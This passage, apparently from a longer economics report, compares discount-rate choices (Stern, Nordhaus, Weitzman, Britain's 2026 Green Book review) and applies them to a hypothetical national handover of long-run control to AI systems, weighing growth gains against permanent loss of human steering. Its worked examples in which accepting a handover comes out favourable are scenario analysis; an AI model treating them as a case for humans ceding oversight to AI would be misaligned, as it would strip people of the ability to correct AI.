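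### Two carbon prices from similar science

Both men based their prices on the present value of the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does over its whole time in the atmosphere. Much of that harm comes many decades later, so the discount rate greatly affects the price.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference δ | 0 | 1.5%, including any hazard |
| Hazard rate h | 0.1% | No separate figure |
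| Elasticity η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth g | 1.3% | About 2% |
| Consumption discount rate r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Carbon price per tonne of CO₂ | $85 | About $10 |
| Present value of $1 million of damage in 100 years | $247,000 | $4,100 |

The two carbon prices are not quite comparable. Stern's $85 applies if the world does nothing about its emissions, and he put the figure at $25–30 if governments stabilised greenhouse gases at the levels he recommended. Nordhaus's $10 is the best price for 2015 in his model.

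Nordhaus also tested the effect of discounting alone by changing ρ and η in his model and leaving the science unchanged. With Stern's values, the 2015 carbon price rose about tenfold, to $98. In another run, he kept ρ at Stern's 0.1% but raised η to 3, which brought the model's return on capital back in line with observed returns. The price fell to about $10. So someone can give later wellbeing almost full weight and still favour a low carbon price, provided later people are much richer and extra money does little for the rich.

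Pure time preference (ρ) accounts for only about a third of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's consumption discount rates, although people often describe the dispute as being about it. The rates differ by 4.1 percentage points, of which 1.4 come from ρ and 2.7 from ηg, the allowance for later people being richer. If Stern had adopted Nordhaus's ρ and kept his other values, his rate would have been 2.8%. At that rate, damage of $1 million in a century would have a present value of $61,000, still about fifteen times Nordhaus's figure.

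Nordhaus's most striking objection to Stern's values involves a small loss that starts late and never ends, which is also the form that the loss from a handover might take. Suppose scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cut consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onwards. With η at 1, losing 0.1% of consumption reduces wellbeing by 0.001 however rich people are, so the result depends on ρ and not on growth. With ρ at 0.1% a year, the weight on 2200 is 0.82 and the expected length of the future after that is 1,000 years. The total loss is therefore 0.001 × 1,000 × 0.82, or 0.82. Giving up 56% of one year's consumption would reduce wellbeing by the same amount, because −ln(1 − 0.56) is 0.82, so Stern's values imply that the world should give up as much as that now to remove the wrinkle. Nordhaus's own values imply a figure of about 0.003%.

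Nordhaus thought the 56% absurd, but it is less absurd than it looks, because losing 0.1% a year for an expected thousand years adds up to about one year's consumption. People probably resist paying partly because they doubt that anybody could know about such a loss two centuries ahead, or because they think people in 2150 could remove the wrinkle more cheaply. Both are good reasons to hesitate before paying to remove the wrinkle, but the second does not apply to a handover of control to AI.

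### Choosing a rate or observing one

Kenneth Arrow and several colleagues named the two sides of this dispute in a 1996 chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Stern took the *prescriptive* approach, which derives the discount rate from ethical judgements about how much future people count and how much inequality matters. Nordhaus defends the *descriptive* approach, which holds that the rate should match the returns people earn on capital.

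The descriptive case is based on the return the money could earn elsewhere. At 5.5%, $1 million invested today grows to $245 million in a century. At Stern's rate of 1.4%, a $1 million climate project is worth doing if it prevents just $4.1 million of damage a century from now. People living then would be far better off with the investment. A government that cares about them should therefore not accept a 1.4% return while 5.5% is available, however much weight it gives to their wellbeing.

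This argument holds only if somebody makes the investment and governments leave it alone for a hundred years. If people today skip the climate project and spend the money on themselves, their descendants get neither the investment nor the cooler climate.

The more basic objection is that people not yet born cannot take part in markets. Interest rates reflect trades among living people, who are mostly weighing their own present against their own later lives. Someone born in 2110 would pay a good deal for a stable climate but cannot bid for one. Defenders of the descriptive approach can answer that the return on capital still measures what a project displaces, whoever's preferences set that return. This is correct, but it settles only what form help for later people should take, not how much help they are owed.

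Descriptive economists also have more than one market return to choose from. Nordhaus used the overall return on capital, which includes a reward for bearing risk. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British Treasury, report that inflation-protected British government bonds were yielding between 1.7% and 2.2% in June 2026, depending on their maturity. They put the extra return on shares at about 5 percentage points. At 2%, roughly the yield on these bonds, damage of $1 million in a century has a present value of $135,000. At 7%, roughly the return on shares, it is $900. A descriptive economist therefore has to decide how risky a policy's benefits are before choosing a market rate, and that decision can matter as much as any ethical one.

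### Dasgupta, Weitzman and the replies

In *Comments on the Stern Review's Economics of Climate Change* (2006), the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta applied Arrow's complaint about excessive saving to Stern's values. He did not object to Stern's low δ, but he did object to setting η at 1. In a simple economy where capital earns 4%, the formula from Arrow's example gives a saving rate of 97.5% with Stern's values, far higher than any society has saved. Dasgupta preferred an η between 2 and 4, which would lower the rate to between 49% and 24%.

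Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, and later Stern himself replied that the 97.5% comes from leaving out technical progress. In Dasgupta's economy, capital does all the producing, so saving is the only way to make later people richer. In a more realistic economy, new technology makes them richer anyway. Suppose owners of capital receive a share a of income Y. The return on capital K is then r = aY/K, and keeping capital growing in step with the economy requires saving gK a year. As a share of income, that is

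s = a · g / r.

If a is one-third, people should save 31% of their income under Stern's values for g and r, and 12% under Nordhaus's. Stern's figure is high, but it doesn't discredit his values.

The reply works less well for an economy run by AI, so Dasgupta's criticism of η = 1 is stronger in a model of an AI boom than in a model of the climate. If machines do every economically valuable task, as Growiec and Prettner expect, almost all income goes to the owners of capital, and a rises towards 1. With 20% growth, ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, the formula then gives a saving rate of 99.5%. Raising η to 2 halves that rate.

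Dasgupta also objected that Stern's values give equal weight to people born at different times but show little concern for income inequality. With η at 1, giving up 1% of income is an equal sacrifice for a poor person and a rich one. People today are poorer than their descendants will probably be, so anyone who cares about inequality should hesitate to ask them for large sacrifices. Stern answered by applying higher values of η to people alive now. If one person has five times the income of another and η is 2, an extra dollar does 25 times as much good for the poorer one. A government should then take a dollar from the richer person to help the poorer one, even if up to 96 cents were lost in the transfer. Few governments act as if they believed this. Dasgupta could fairly reply that they should redistribute more, so Stern's answer shows what a high η implies but not that it is wrong.

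Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, thought Stern's values extreme too. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he suggested 2% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for g. These values make r 6%, and the present value of damage a century away is then a hundred times smaller than at Stern's 1.4%. But he thought Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. Nobody can rule out warming so severe that future people are much poorer than people today. The Ramsey rule with steady growth leaves out such futures, though preventing damage does the most good in them. On this view, cutting emissions resembles buying insurance, and the case for it depends more on the chance of disaster than on whether δ is 0 or 2%.

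Stern largely accepted the point about risk and later said his review had underestimated the dangers. This brought the two men closer on policy but not on δ.

### What experts recommend

*Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje, tested whether economists were as divided as the dispute made them look. It surveyed more than 200 experts, mostly economists who had published on discounting. The median recommended rate for safe, long-term public projects was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that figure acceptable. The median answers for the components of the rate were 0.5% for δ, 1 for η and 1.6% for growth. Most respondents did not get their recommended rate just by combining their own answers using the Ramsey rule, so some reached 2% by other routes.

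For a handover, the experts' disagreement on δ matters more than their agreement on r. The most common answer for δ was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. With h at 0.1%, the fifty-year handover passes only if the yearly loss is below 5% of the yearly gain when δ is zero, 35% at the median and 82% at the mean. Experts who all accept a 2% rate for a railway could therefore disagree about whether to hand over control.

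Nesje and the same colleagues later surveyed philosophers too, and reported the results in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023). That agreement is encouraging for climate policy, because a government can adopt a path without settling the reasons for it. It is less reassuring for a handover of control to AI, because reasons that support the same emissions policy may support different decisions about a handover. For example, a philosopher who wants strong climate policy because later people have rights will not be persuaded to support a handover by the promise that it would make those people rich.

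For the 2026 British review, Freeman and Groom ran a new survey of a wide range of stakeholders. Respondents mostly wanted the government to keep deriving its rate from social welfare rather than market returns. They thought its η of 1 was too low, and many expected growth in consumption to slow from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. Freeman and Groom also found the responses consistent with a safe rate of 2%.

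All these surveys asked about discount rates for public policy in general. Broad support for a 2% rate is good evidence about how economists would appraise a project such as a flood barrier, which has little effect on economic growth.

### Official rates in the United States

For twenty years, American agencies assessing new regulations used two discount rates, 3% and 7%. They came from Circular A-4, guidance issued in 2003 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that reviews regulations. The 7% was an estimate of the return on private capital. The 3% was roughly the average yield on ten-year government bonds, after inflation, over the previous thirty years.

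In 2023 the OMB repeated the second calculation with the average from 1993 to 2022 (*Circular A-4 Appendix*, 2023). Interest rates had fallen, so the result was 2%. *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article on the revision, explains that the OMB also dropped the 7% rate and told agencies to adjust the cost of any private investment that a regulation displaced, then use the same rate for everything. The change gave much more weight to later generations, though it was based on bond prices and not on a new ethical view about those generations.

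In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, ordering the OMB to withdraw the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 one. The present value of $1 million of harm in a century fell from $135,000 at 2% to $50,000 at the restored 3% rate, and to $900 at 7%. EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, complains in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that nearly ten months later there had been no call for peer review or public comment. COBRA, one of the Environmental Protection Agency's tools for calculating benefits, still used 2% by default, and the agency told staff to enter the restored rates by hand.

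The OMB still uses forecasts of government borrowing costs to update the discount rates in a separate document, Circular A-94. For decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, OMB (2026) sets rates of 3.4% over three years to 4.1% over thirty, not adjusted for inflation.

### The 2026 review in Britain

Britain moved in the opposite direction, from basing its discount rate on markets to basing it on ethics. According to HM Treasury, the rate until 2003 reflected what money would have earned in the private sector. The Treasury then adopted the Ramsey rule, which produced the 3.5% rate. By 2025, critics were complaining that this rate undervalued projects meant to transform a region over decades, and in December the Treasury asked Freeman and Groom to review it. In its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, CETEx, a research centre at the London School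 of Economics, urged the Treasury to keep the welfare-based approach.

Freeman and Groom reported on 30 June 2026. They kept that approach but changed most of the numbers.

| | Existing rate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Safe rate | 2.5% | 1.875%, adjusted to 2% |
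| Addition for catastrophe or project risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999, which Britain has not matched recently. The new adjustment for disasters lowers the rate because the chance of a deep slump makes safe savings more valuable. Freeman and Groom treat the Ramsey rule as approximate. They compared its 1.875% with bond yields, their survey and other countries' guidance before settling on 2%. They think people commonly overstate the gap between welfare-based and market rates, which were nearly the same for safe investments in 2026. Stern and Nordhaus would disagree less if they started from 2026 bond yields. The agreement between the two rates depends partly on the year, and Freeman and Groom acknowledge that bond yields were well below the Treasury's safe rate for much of the recent past.

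The 1% in the second-to-last row matters more for a handover than the headline half-point cut in the rate for goods. The Treasury had treated the 1% mainly as an allowance for catastrophe, which made it part of ρ, the rate for wellbeing. Freeman and Groom keep the number but reinterpret it as an allowance for the risk that a project's benefits will be smallest when people are poorest. Under that interpretation, it doesn't affect how much later wellbeing counts, so ρ falls by a full point, from 1.5% to 0.5%. The fifty-year handover then passes only if the yearly loss is below 28% of the yearly gain, compared with 112% at the old value.

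They also recommended a single official rate for any given risk and date, which would end the Treasury's practice of testing very long projects with δ at zero as well as 0.5%. For projects that affect later generations, officials would instead publish the undiscounted gains and losses for each period, so that people can discuss fairness separately. This seems an improvement, because a minister who sees two present values, one for each δ, can learn from them that the ethical choice matters, but not who loses or when.

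At first, the Treasury promised only to consider the findings carefully (HM Treasury, *Green Book Review 2025 One year on*, 2026). On 4 September, it announced that it would cut the discount rate to 3% to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing" (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). The Chancellor confirmed the cut in the October Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026), and promised to review the rate every five years. For a benefit thirty years away, the cut raises the weight from 0.36 to 0.41.

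### What carries over to a handover

Freeman and Groom recommend their discount rate for smaller and simpler projects, and would not apply it to an offer like the consortium's. For transformational projects, which may change the economy's growth rate, they want an explicit welfare analysis. They also think "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open, handle irreversible lock-in better than standard discounting does. *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), similarly asks whether tools designed for incremental decisions are enough for projects meant to bring about fundamental change.

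Testing each value by its consequences, as Nordhaus did with the wrinkle and Dasgupta with saving, is also useful for decisions about a handover to AI. A value that favours the present in one problem may do the opposite in another. A high η lowers the carbon price by making losses to rich descendants seem small. In a handover, rich descendants receive the extra wealth, so a high η makes the gains seem small. The figures that follow set today's consumption at 1 and scale wellbeing so that one more unit of consumption now would add 1. In year 30 the boom raises consumption from 1.8 to about 400, which adds 5.4 to wellbeing if η is 1, 2.6 at the 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend, and only 0.55 at Nordhaus's 2. Somebody who used η = 2 to argue for a modest climate policy would have to accept that it removes nine-tenths of the boom's benefit in that year, compared with η = 1.

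Weitzman's argument about insurance also applies here. The ability to overrule AI systems is worth little if they govern well and a great deal if they govern badly, so keeping it resembles having insurance. Freeman and Groom recommend a lower discount rate, 1.5% for the first thirty years, for projects such as pandemic preparation whose benefits come mainly when society is in trouble. Under their schedules of declining rates, £1 million of such benefits a century from now has a present value of about £337,000, compared with £75,000 for an ordinary project. The gap suggests how much an analyst could get wrong by treating human steering as an ordinary benefit, though neither figure is an estimate of what steering is worth.

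The descriptive approach is poorly suited to decisions about handing long-run control to AI. Analysts can price much of the damage from warming because farmland, houses and sea walls have market prices. A country's permanent ability to govern itself has no market price, and any price today's voters set would leave out the views of future people, to whom it also belongs. The argument from investment returns also assumes that money can compensate later people. After a handover they might have plenty of money, but they could not use it to buy control back, and AI systems would decide what happened to any fund set aside for them. If the loss turned out to be larger than expected, they would have no way to enforce a claim for more.

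Market returns also combine the results of many investments, some of which failed. Economists once used this to argue that a government with thousands of projects could ignore the risk of each one, since good and bad luck would roughly cancel out. Freeman and Groom find that argument hard to defend even for ordinary public spending. It does not apply to a handover, which a country can try only once and which affects everything else it does. Climate policy leaves some room to correct a mistaken discount rate, because a government that has set its carbon price too low can raise it later, although it cannot easily remove the carbon already emitted. Britain has changed its rate after 23 years and will review it again within five. If a country accepted the consortium's offer on the strength of the 2026 rate, it could not reverse that decision when the rate was revised in 2031.

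## Uncertain discount rates and the chance that there is no future

Nobody knows what discount rate will turn out to be right for 2126. In 1998 Martin Weitzman showed that we should handle this uncertainty by averaging the discount factors implied by the plausible rates, not the rates themselves. Averaging the factors gives the far future much more weight. The same reasoning applies to the hazard rate h, which matters even more for a handover because it discounts wellbeing as well as money.

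### Averaging weights instead of rates

Suppose the right rate for goods is either 1% or 7% a year, with equal odds, and whichever is right stays right for ever. The average rate is 4%, which gives £1 in a hundred years a weight of 0.018. But what a government wants to know is the present value of that pound, which is £0.37 if the rate is 1% and £0.0009 if it is 7%. The average of those two values is £0.18, ten times as much. The *effective rate* is the single constant rate that would give the same weight:

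R(t) = −(1/t) · ln(½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.07t))

| Years ahead | Average of the two weights | Weight at the average rate of 4% | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 3.6% |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.025 | 0.000006 | 1.2% |

The effective rate falls because the 7% case soon contributes almost nothing to the average weight, only about a quarter of one per cent by year 100. The average is then about half the weight in the 1% case, and this one-time halving adds less to the effective annual rate the more years it is spread over. The effective rate therefore approaches 1%, the lowest rate that had any chance of being right.

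In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman used the discount rates preferred by just over 2,000 economists. These averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3%. Treating the spread as a probability distribution, he found that the rate for each additional year should fall from 4% now to 1.2% in a century and 0.5% in three centuries.

The decline depends on persistent uncertainty. If a new coin toss set the rate at 1% or 7% each year, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would stay just under 4%. Freeman and Groom find only a weak correlation, 0.12, between British consumption growth in one year and the next, so past growth alone gives little support for a steep decline. Uncertainty about AI looks more like a single toss, because whether machines can do all economically valuable work is a lasting fact about the technology. A country that is wrong about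 it will be wrong for many years.

### Present value against future value

In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier noticed that the same reasoning gives the opposite answer when applied to future values instead of present values. Take a project that costs £1 million now and pays £20 million in a hundred years. Using Weitzman's average weight, the payment is worth £3.7 million today, so the project passes. But the government could instead invest the £1 million for a century. It would grow to £2.7 million at 1% or £1,097 million at 7%. The average is £550 million, far more than the project's £20 million, so the project fails. By this method, the effective rate is 6.3% at 100 years and rises towards 7% over longer periods.

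The two tests disagree because one is based on a pound today being equally valuable in both worlds, and the other on a pound a century from now being equally valuable in both. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010 by valuing each pound by how much good it does. In the 7% world, people in a century are likely to be very rich, so an extra pound then is worth only 0.0009 of a pound now. In the 1% world it is worth 0.37. A century from now, the project is £17.3 million ahead of the alternative investment in the 1% world and £1,077 million behind it in the 7% world. Multiplying by those values gives a gain of £6.4 million and a loss of £1.0 million in today's terms. The average is a gain of £2.7 million, the same net benefit as in the first test.

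Weitzman's conclusion holds if an extra pound today is worth the same whichever rate turns out to be right. If it isn't, the probabilities assigned to the rates need adjusting, but lasting uncertainty still tends to lower the effective rate. Greaves reported in 2017 that economists broadly accepted something like Weitzman's original result but still disagreed about why it holds.

### When the disagreement is moral

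Some of the economists in Weitzman's survey disagreed about growth and returns, and others about how much future people should count. Freeman and Groom point out that he gave every opinion equal weight, and that economists have since questioned this. The objection seems especially strong for δ, because we can eventually check which of two growth forecasts was closer, but no future event will show whether δ should have been zero.

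Someone unsure about δ could still assign each moral view a probability of being correct and average the weights the views give to each future year. Suppose δ is equally likely to be zero or 1.4%, and h is 0.1%. The fifty-year handover raises yearly wellbeing by b for fifty years and lowers it by k ever after. It passes if k is below 5% of b on the first view, or below 112% of b on the second. Averaging the weights gives a limit of 8.5%, close to the first view's, because far more is at stake if later people get full weight.

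But this average assumes that a unit of wellbeing today counts equally on both views. If the weights on each view are instead scaled to add up to the same total over the whole future, the limit becomes 40%. Gollier's puzzle was similar, because its answer depended on the date at which a pound counted the same. The value of money to richer and poorer people resolved that puzzle, but nothing comparable resolves this one. Weitzman's result is therefore a good reason to use a low rate when the facts are uncertain, but a much weaker reason when the ethics are uncertain.

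### House prices and bond yields

Housing markets offer some evidence about how people value money a century or more away. In Britain and Singapore, many homes are sold as leaseholds, which last for a fixed term, often between 99 and 999 years, and others as freeholds, which last forever. The price gap between a hundred-year leasehold and an identical freehold is what buyers will pay for the use of the home after the first century. If rents were constant and buyers discounted at 5%, that gap would be under 1% of the freehold price.

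Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel compared such homes in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015) and found a gap of more than 10%. This implies a discount rate below 2.6% for rents a century away, even though rents are risky income. The rate has to cover growth, risk and any chance that the home or its owners will no longer exist, which leaves little room for a yearly hazard of 1%. But living people set this rate, like bond yields, for money and not for the wellbeing of later generations.

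Investors who expect AI to bring a boom or a catastrophe have less reason to save, which should raise bond yields. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) derive this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* from the Ramsey rule and several more complicated models. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years gain little from having more money then, so they save less now and interest rates rise. Rates also rise if people expect to be dead by then, because they would have no use for savings. Data from inflation-linked bonds in four countries, and from inflation forecasts in 89, support the link between expected growth and interest rates. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues argued that low real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds meant either that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were greatly underestimating how soon it would come.

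Low rates are weaker evidence than this suggests. If investors saw a 10% chance that AI would make money useless within thirty years, through extinction or abundance, the price of a thirty-year bond would fall by 10%. That would raise its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points, which is easy to miss among the other influences on bond yields.

Yields have also moved the wrong way. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by leading AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their expected date for general AI. In a simple model, explaining the falls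 would require the average release to have lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

Andrews and Farboodi find those changes surprisingly large and consider other explanations. News of faster progress may enrich people who save most of what they gain, and yields fall when those people buy bonds. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Yields may also depend on whether a new model is open. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) separates open models, which anyone can download, from closed ones, and finds that yields rose around open releases. Because so many things affect bond yields, they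 are a poor guide to what investors expect from AI.

Even a perfectly informed bond market would not reveal the hazard rate, which a country needs to know when deciding on a handover. Suppose δ is zero, η is 1 and the interest rate is 2%. That could mean 1.9% growth and a hazard of 0.1%, or 0.1% growth and a hazard of 1.9%. Bond prices would be the same in both cases, but wellbeing in a century would have a weight of 0.90 in the first and 0.15 in the second. Disempowerment is even harder to detect, because bond prices would be the same whether a population had become rich and lost control or had only become rich.

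### The yearly chance of extinction

A risk of extinction discounts every later benefit because extinction is permanent. If humanity dies out in year 20, it loses year 21 and every year after that. Reaching year t therefore requires surviving every earlier year. With a constant hazard rate h, the probability of doing so is e^(−ht), and the future lasts 1/h years on average.

| Source of the hazard | h per year | Chance of extinction within a century | Average length of the future | Fifty-year handover passes if k is below |
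|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 years | 5% of b |
| Martin Rees's even chance of surviving the century | 0.7% | 50% | 144 years | 41% of b |
| British catastrophe term before 2026 | 1% | 63% | 100 years | 65% of b |

The last column sets δ at zero, so the rows differ only because of beliefs about survival. Even Stern's figure is less cautious than it sounds. Beard and Kaczmarek note that if it were true today, people would be more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash.

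The British 1% comes from a rough 1992 estimate of how likely people thought the end of mankind was. Freeman and Groom observe that Britain's annual death rate is similar. The two numbers have little to do with each other, because if one person in a hundred dies each year and births replace them, a century from now there will be just as many people to benefit from a policy. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with the same total wellbeing every year, but people die at 65 in one and at 70 in the other. A rate based on individual deaths would still discount the first society's future more heavily. Freeman and Groom therefore reject mortality as a reason for discounting, and regard a 1% yearly chance of extinction as too high.

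They would also keep extinction risk out of the standard rate, because its size is very uncertain and a constant rate cannot represent a risk that changes over time or depends on policy. This is reasonable for roads and hospitals, but for a handover to AI it means the chance of survival must be estimated separately for each option.

The case for a handover depends heavily on whether the danger is temporary. If the hazard is 1% a year for the next fifty years and 0.01% after that, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving the dangerous period and could then expect another 10,000 years. The fifty-year handover then passes only if k is under 0.65% of b, compared with 65% if the hazard stays at 1%. The two futures are equally dangerous for the first fifty years, which is as long as anyone now alive is likely to be making decisions, so a rate estimated from present dangers would miss this hundredfold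 difference.

### Growth, safety and the hazard after a handover

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell give a reason to expect the danger to pass. In 2020 each built a model in which growth first raises the risk of extinction and later lowers it, and they developed the idea together in *Existential Risk and Growth*. As Chow and colleagues summarise Aschenbrenner's version, society can invest in technology that raises consumption or in technology that lowers the risk of death. A poor society puts more into consumption and accepts growing risk. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, and staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable, so they shift their effort to safety and the risk falls.

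The risk of extinction can be an argument for a boom, because faster growth may end a dangerous period sooner. Suppose the period ends once consumption is ten times today's level, and the risk of extinction until then is 0.5% a year. At 2% growth, the period lasts 115 years and the total chance of extinction is 44%. At 20% growth, it lasts under twelve years and the chance falls to 6%.

However, the danger may come from each new invention rather than from the time spent at a dangerous level of technology. If so, faster growth packs the same risks into fewer years and leaves less time to prepare for each one. A handover also removes people from a decision that Aschenbrenner's model depends on. In the model, the hazard falls because society values its survival and moves resources to protect it. After a handover, the AI systems would have to make that decision because people no longer could.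 The argument for growing quickly out of danger is therefore much stronger for a boom that people still control.

A handover might lower the hazard, for instance if AI systems detected engineered diseases early or prevented nuclear war. It might also raise the hazard, because nobody could correct a system that was gradually making the world unliveable. Suppose refusing leaves h at 0.1%, while accepting brings a one-off 5% chance of extinction and then halves h to 0.05%. With δ at zero and no boom, refusing gives an expected 1,000 years and accepting gives 1,900. The country could accept even if losing control permanently reduced everyone's wellbeing by 47%. With δ at 1.4%, it should refuse even if losing control did not reduce wellbeing at all, because the initial 5% risk outweighs the discounted benefit of a lower hazard over the following centuries.

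So a low δ does not always count against a handover, because it makes permanent effects important and greater safety can be one of them. A country that wants that safety would still need to ask whether reversible delegation could provide most of it.

The philosopher David Thorstad starts from the opposite assumption, that the danger is both high and lasting. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he gives every century the same value v and the same chance q of ending in extinction. The expected value V of the future then satisfies V = (1 − q)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − q)/q. If people removed all the risk from this century and left later centuries as they were, the future would be worth v + V. They would gain v, the value of one century, however large q is. A higher q means there is more risk to remove but also less future to save, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

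The objection also shrinks a permanent loss of steering, since people would not be around for long to suffer it, but the effect is modest unless the risk is extreme. At a 20% chance of extinction every century, the fifty-year handover still passes only when k is under 12% of b. No one can be confident that the risk will stay that high. If there is an even chance that the hazard is really 0.01% a year, averaging the weights as Weitzman did lowers the limit to just under 1%. Thorstad's argument works well against people who are certain that danger will remain high, but is much weaker once they admit some chance that it will not.

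### Disasters with survivors and the dismal theorem

The chance of extinction raises the discount rate for goods, but most catastrophes leave survivors, and the chance of one of those lowers it. This is why Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point for economic disasters. Suppose consumption grows at 1.5% a year for a century, η is 1.25 and δ is zero, which gives a discount rate of 1.875%. A 5% chance that humanity will be extinct by the end of the century raises the rate to 1.93%. A 5% chance that people will instead survive with half of today's consumption lowers it to 1.33%.

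In 2009 Weitzman took this argument to its extreme with what he called the *dismal theorem*. If η is 2, an extra unit does a hundred times as much good when consumption is ten times lower. If each further tenfold fall in consumption is a thousand times less likely than the one before, the worst cases add very little to the expected value of an extra unit. But if each is only ten times less likely, every step down adds ten times as much as the last, and the total is infinite. Society should then give up almost everything it has to pass one guaranteed unit of goods to the future. Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the climate could be of the second kind, because people have too little experience of extreme warming to rule out its worst effects.

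He did not think society should spend everything. There has to be some limit on how bad a loss can be, and he proposed deriving one from what people will pay to reduce risks to their lives. But the result then depends almost entirely on that limit. In the example above, which starts with a 10% chance of a tenfold fall, an extra unit is worth about 111 times its normal value if consumption cannot fall below a hundredth of its usual level, and about 1,111 times if it cannot fall below a thousandth.

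William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where disasters become rarer very slowly as they become worse and the harm from losing the last bit of consumption is unlimited. Someone who saw that harm as unlimited would give up nearly everything to avoid even a tiny chance of catastrophe, and nobody behaves like that. Nordhaus added that a society could detect catastrophic warming and act before the worst arrived.

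His point about preferences seems right, and it applies to AI as much as to the climate. If wellbeing cannot become infinitely bad, the theorem fails. Even if it held, it would give no clear advice about a handover, because refusing could also lead to disaster, such as a pandemic that the AI systems would have stopped, and two infinite expected losses cannot be compared. Nordhaus's point about learning is less reassuring for AI. People can notice rising temperatures and change course, but after a handover they can no longer act on what they learn.

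### Comparisons that hold at any discount rate

Some comparisons avoid the dispute over the rate. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that δ dropped out of a model by the economist Charles Jones, which weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord worked out when this happens.

Let D(t) be the weight on wellbeing at time t for any reason connected with time, S(t) the chance of surviving until then, N(t) the population and u(t) average wellbeing. The value of the future is

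V = ∫ D(t) · S(t) · N(t) · u(t) dt.

Suppose a technology would multiply wellbeing by a factor m at every date, but humanity has only a probability p of surviving its introduction. If the future without the technology is worth V, and the technology changes nothing else, the future with it is worth p · m · V. This is more than V whenever p is greater than 1/m. The discount rate, the size of the population and all later risks don't affect this condition, because they enter only through V, which cancels. A permanent 25% improvement in wellbeing justifies the technology if the chance of survival is above 80%, whether the discount rate δ is zero or 5%.

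The result applies to some handovers of control to AI. A reader objected to Ord that most of the danger from AI comes from AI systems or bad people gaining control of the long-run future, rather than from extinction. The formula can allow for this if such an outcome also multiplies wellbeing by a constant. Suppose a handover has an 80% chance of raising wellbeing by half forever and a 20% chance of leaving people with a tenth of the wellbeing they would have had. The expected factor is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.22, which is above 1, so on this measure the country should accept the handover at any discount rate.

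The consortium's offer falls outside the class because its gains come during the boom and its losses come afterwards. No single factor describes both, so the weight on later years decides the result. The same is true if the loss of steering grows over time, as it probably would. In the early years AI systems would still be pursuing goals that living people had chosen, but being unable to change those goals would matter more as circumstances and people changed. A handover also falls outside the class if it changes the later chance of extinction or the number of people who will live.

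It also doesn't cover delay, as Ord acknowledges. Suppose a handover would permanently raise wellbeing by half, but carries a 10% risk of extinction if the country accepts now, or 5% if it waits ten years and makes the systems safer. Accepting now multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.35. Waiting leaves the first ten years unchanged and multiplies the expected value of everything after them by 1.425. If wellbeing and population would otherwise stay steady, waiting is better only if ρ is below about 1.9% a year.

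## When greater wealth cannot make up for lost control

The growth term in the Ramsey rule, ηg, lowers the weight on later goods because they will probably go to richer people. With 10% growth and η at 1.5, it adds 15 percentage points to r. Ignoring δ and h, losing £1 million of goods thirty years from now then counts the same as losing about £11,000 today. With 2% growth, the equivalent loss today would be about £407,000. So the faster the growth AI developers promise, the less later losses of money seem to matter, including losses their own systems cause.

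It is correct to discount a small loss to people who really have become twenty times richer. But handing over control is a large change that could leave people poorer, and much of what they would lose is not money.

### Valuing the boom with and without it

The usual way to value a project is to multiply its net benefit in each year by the worth of one extra unit of consumption in that year. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, call a project non-marginal if it is too large for this shortcut to give roughly the right change in wellbeing. With η at 1, raising consumption by 10% raises wellbeing by ln(1.1), or 0.095. The shortcut gives 0.100, which is 5% too high.

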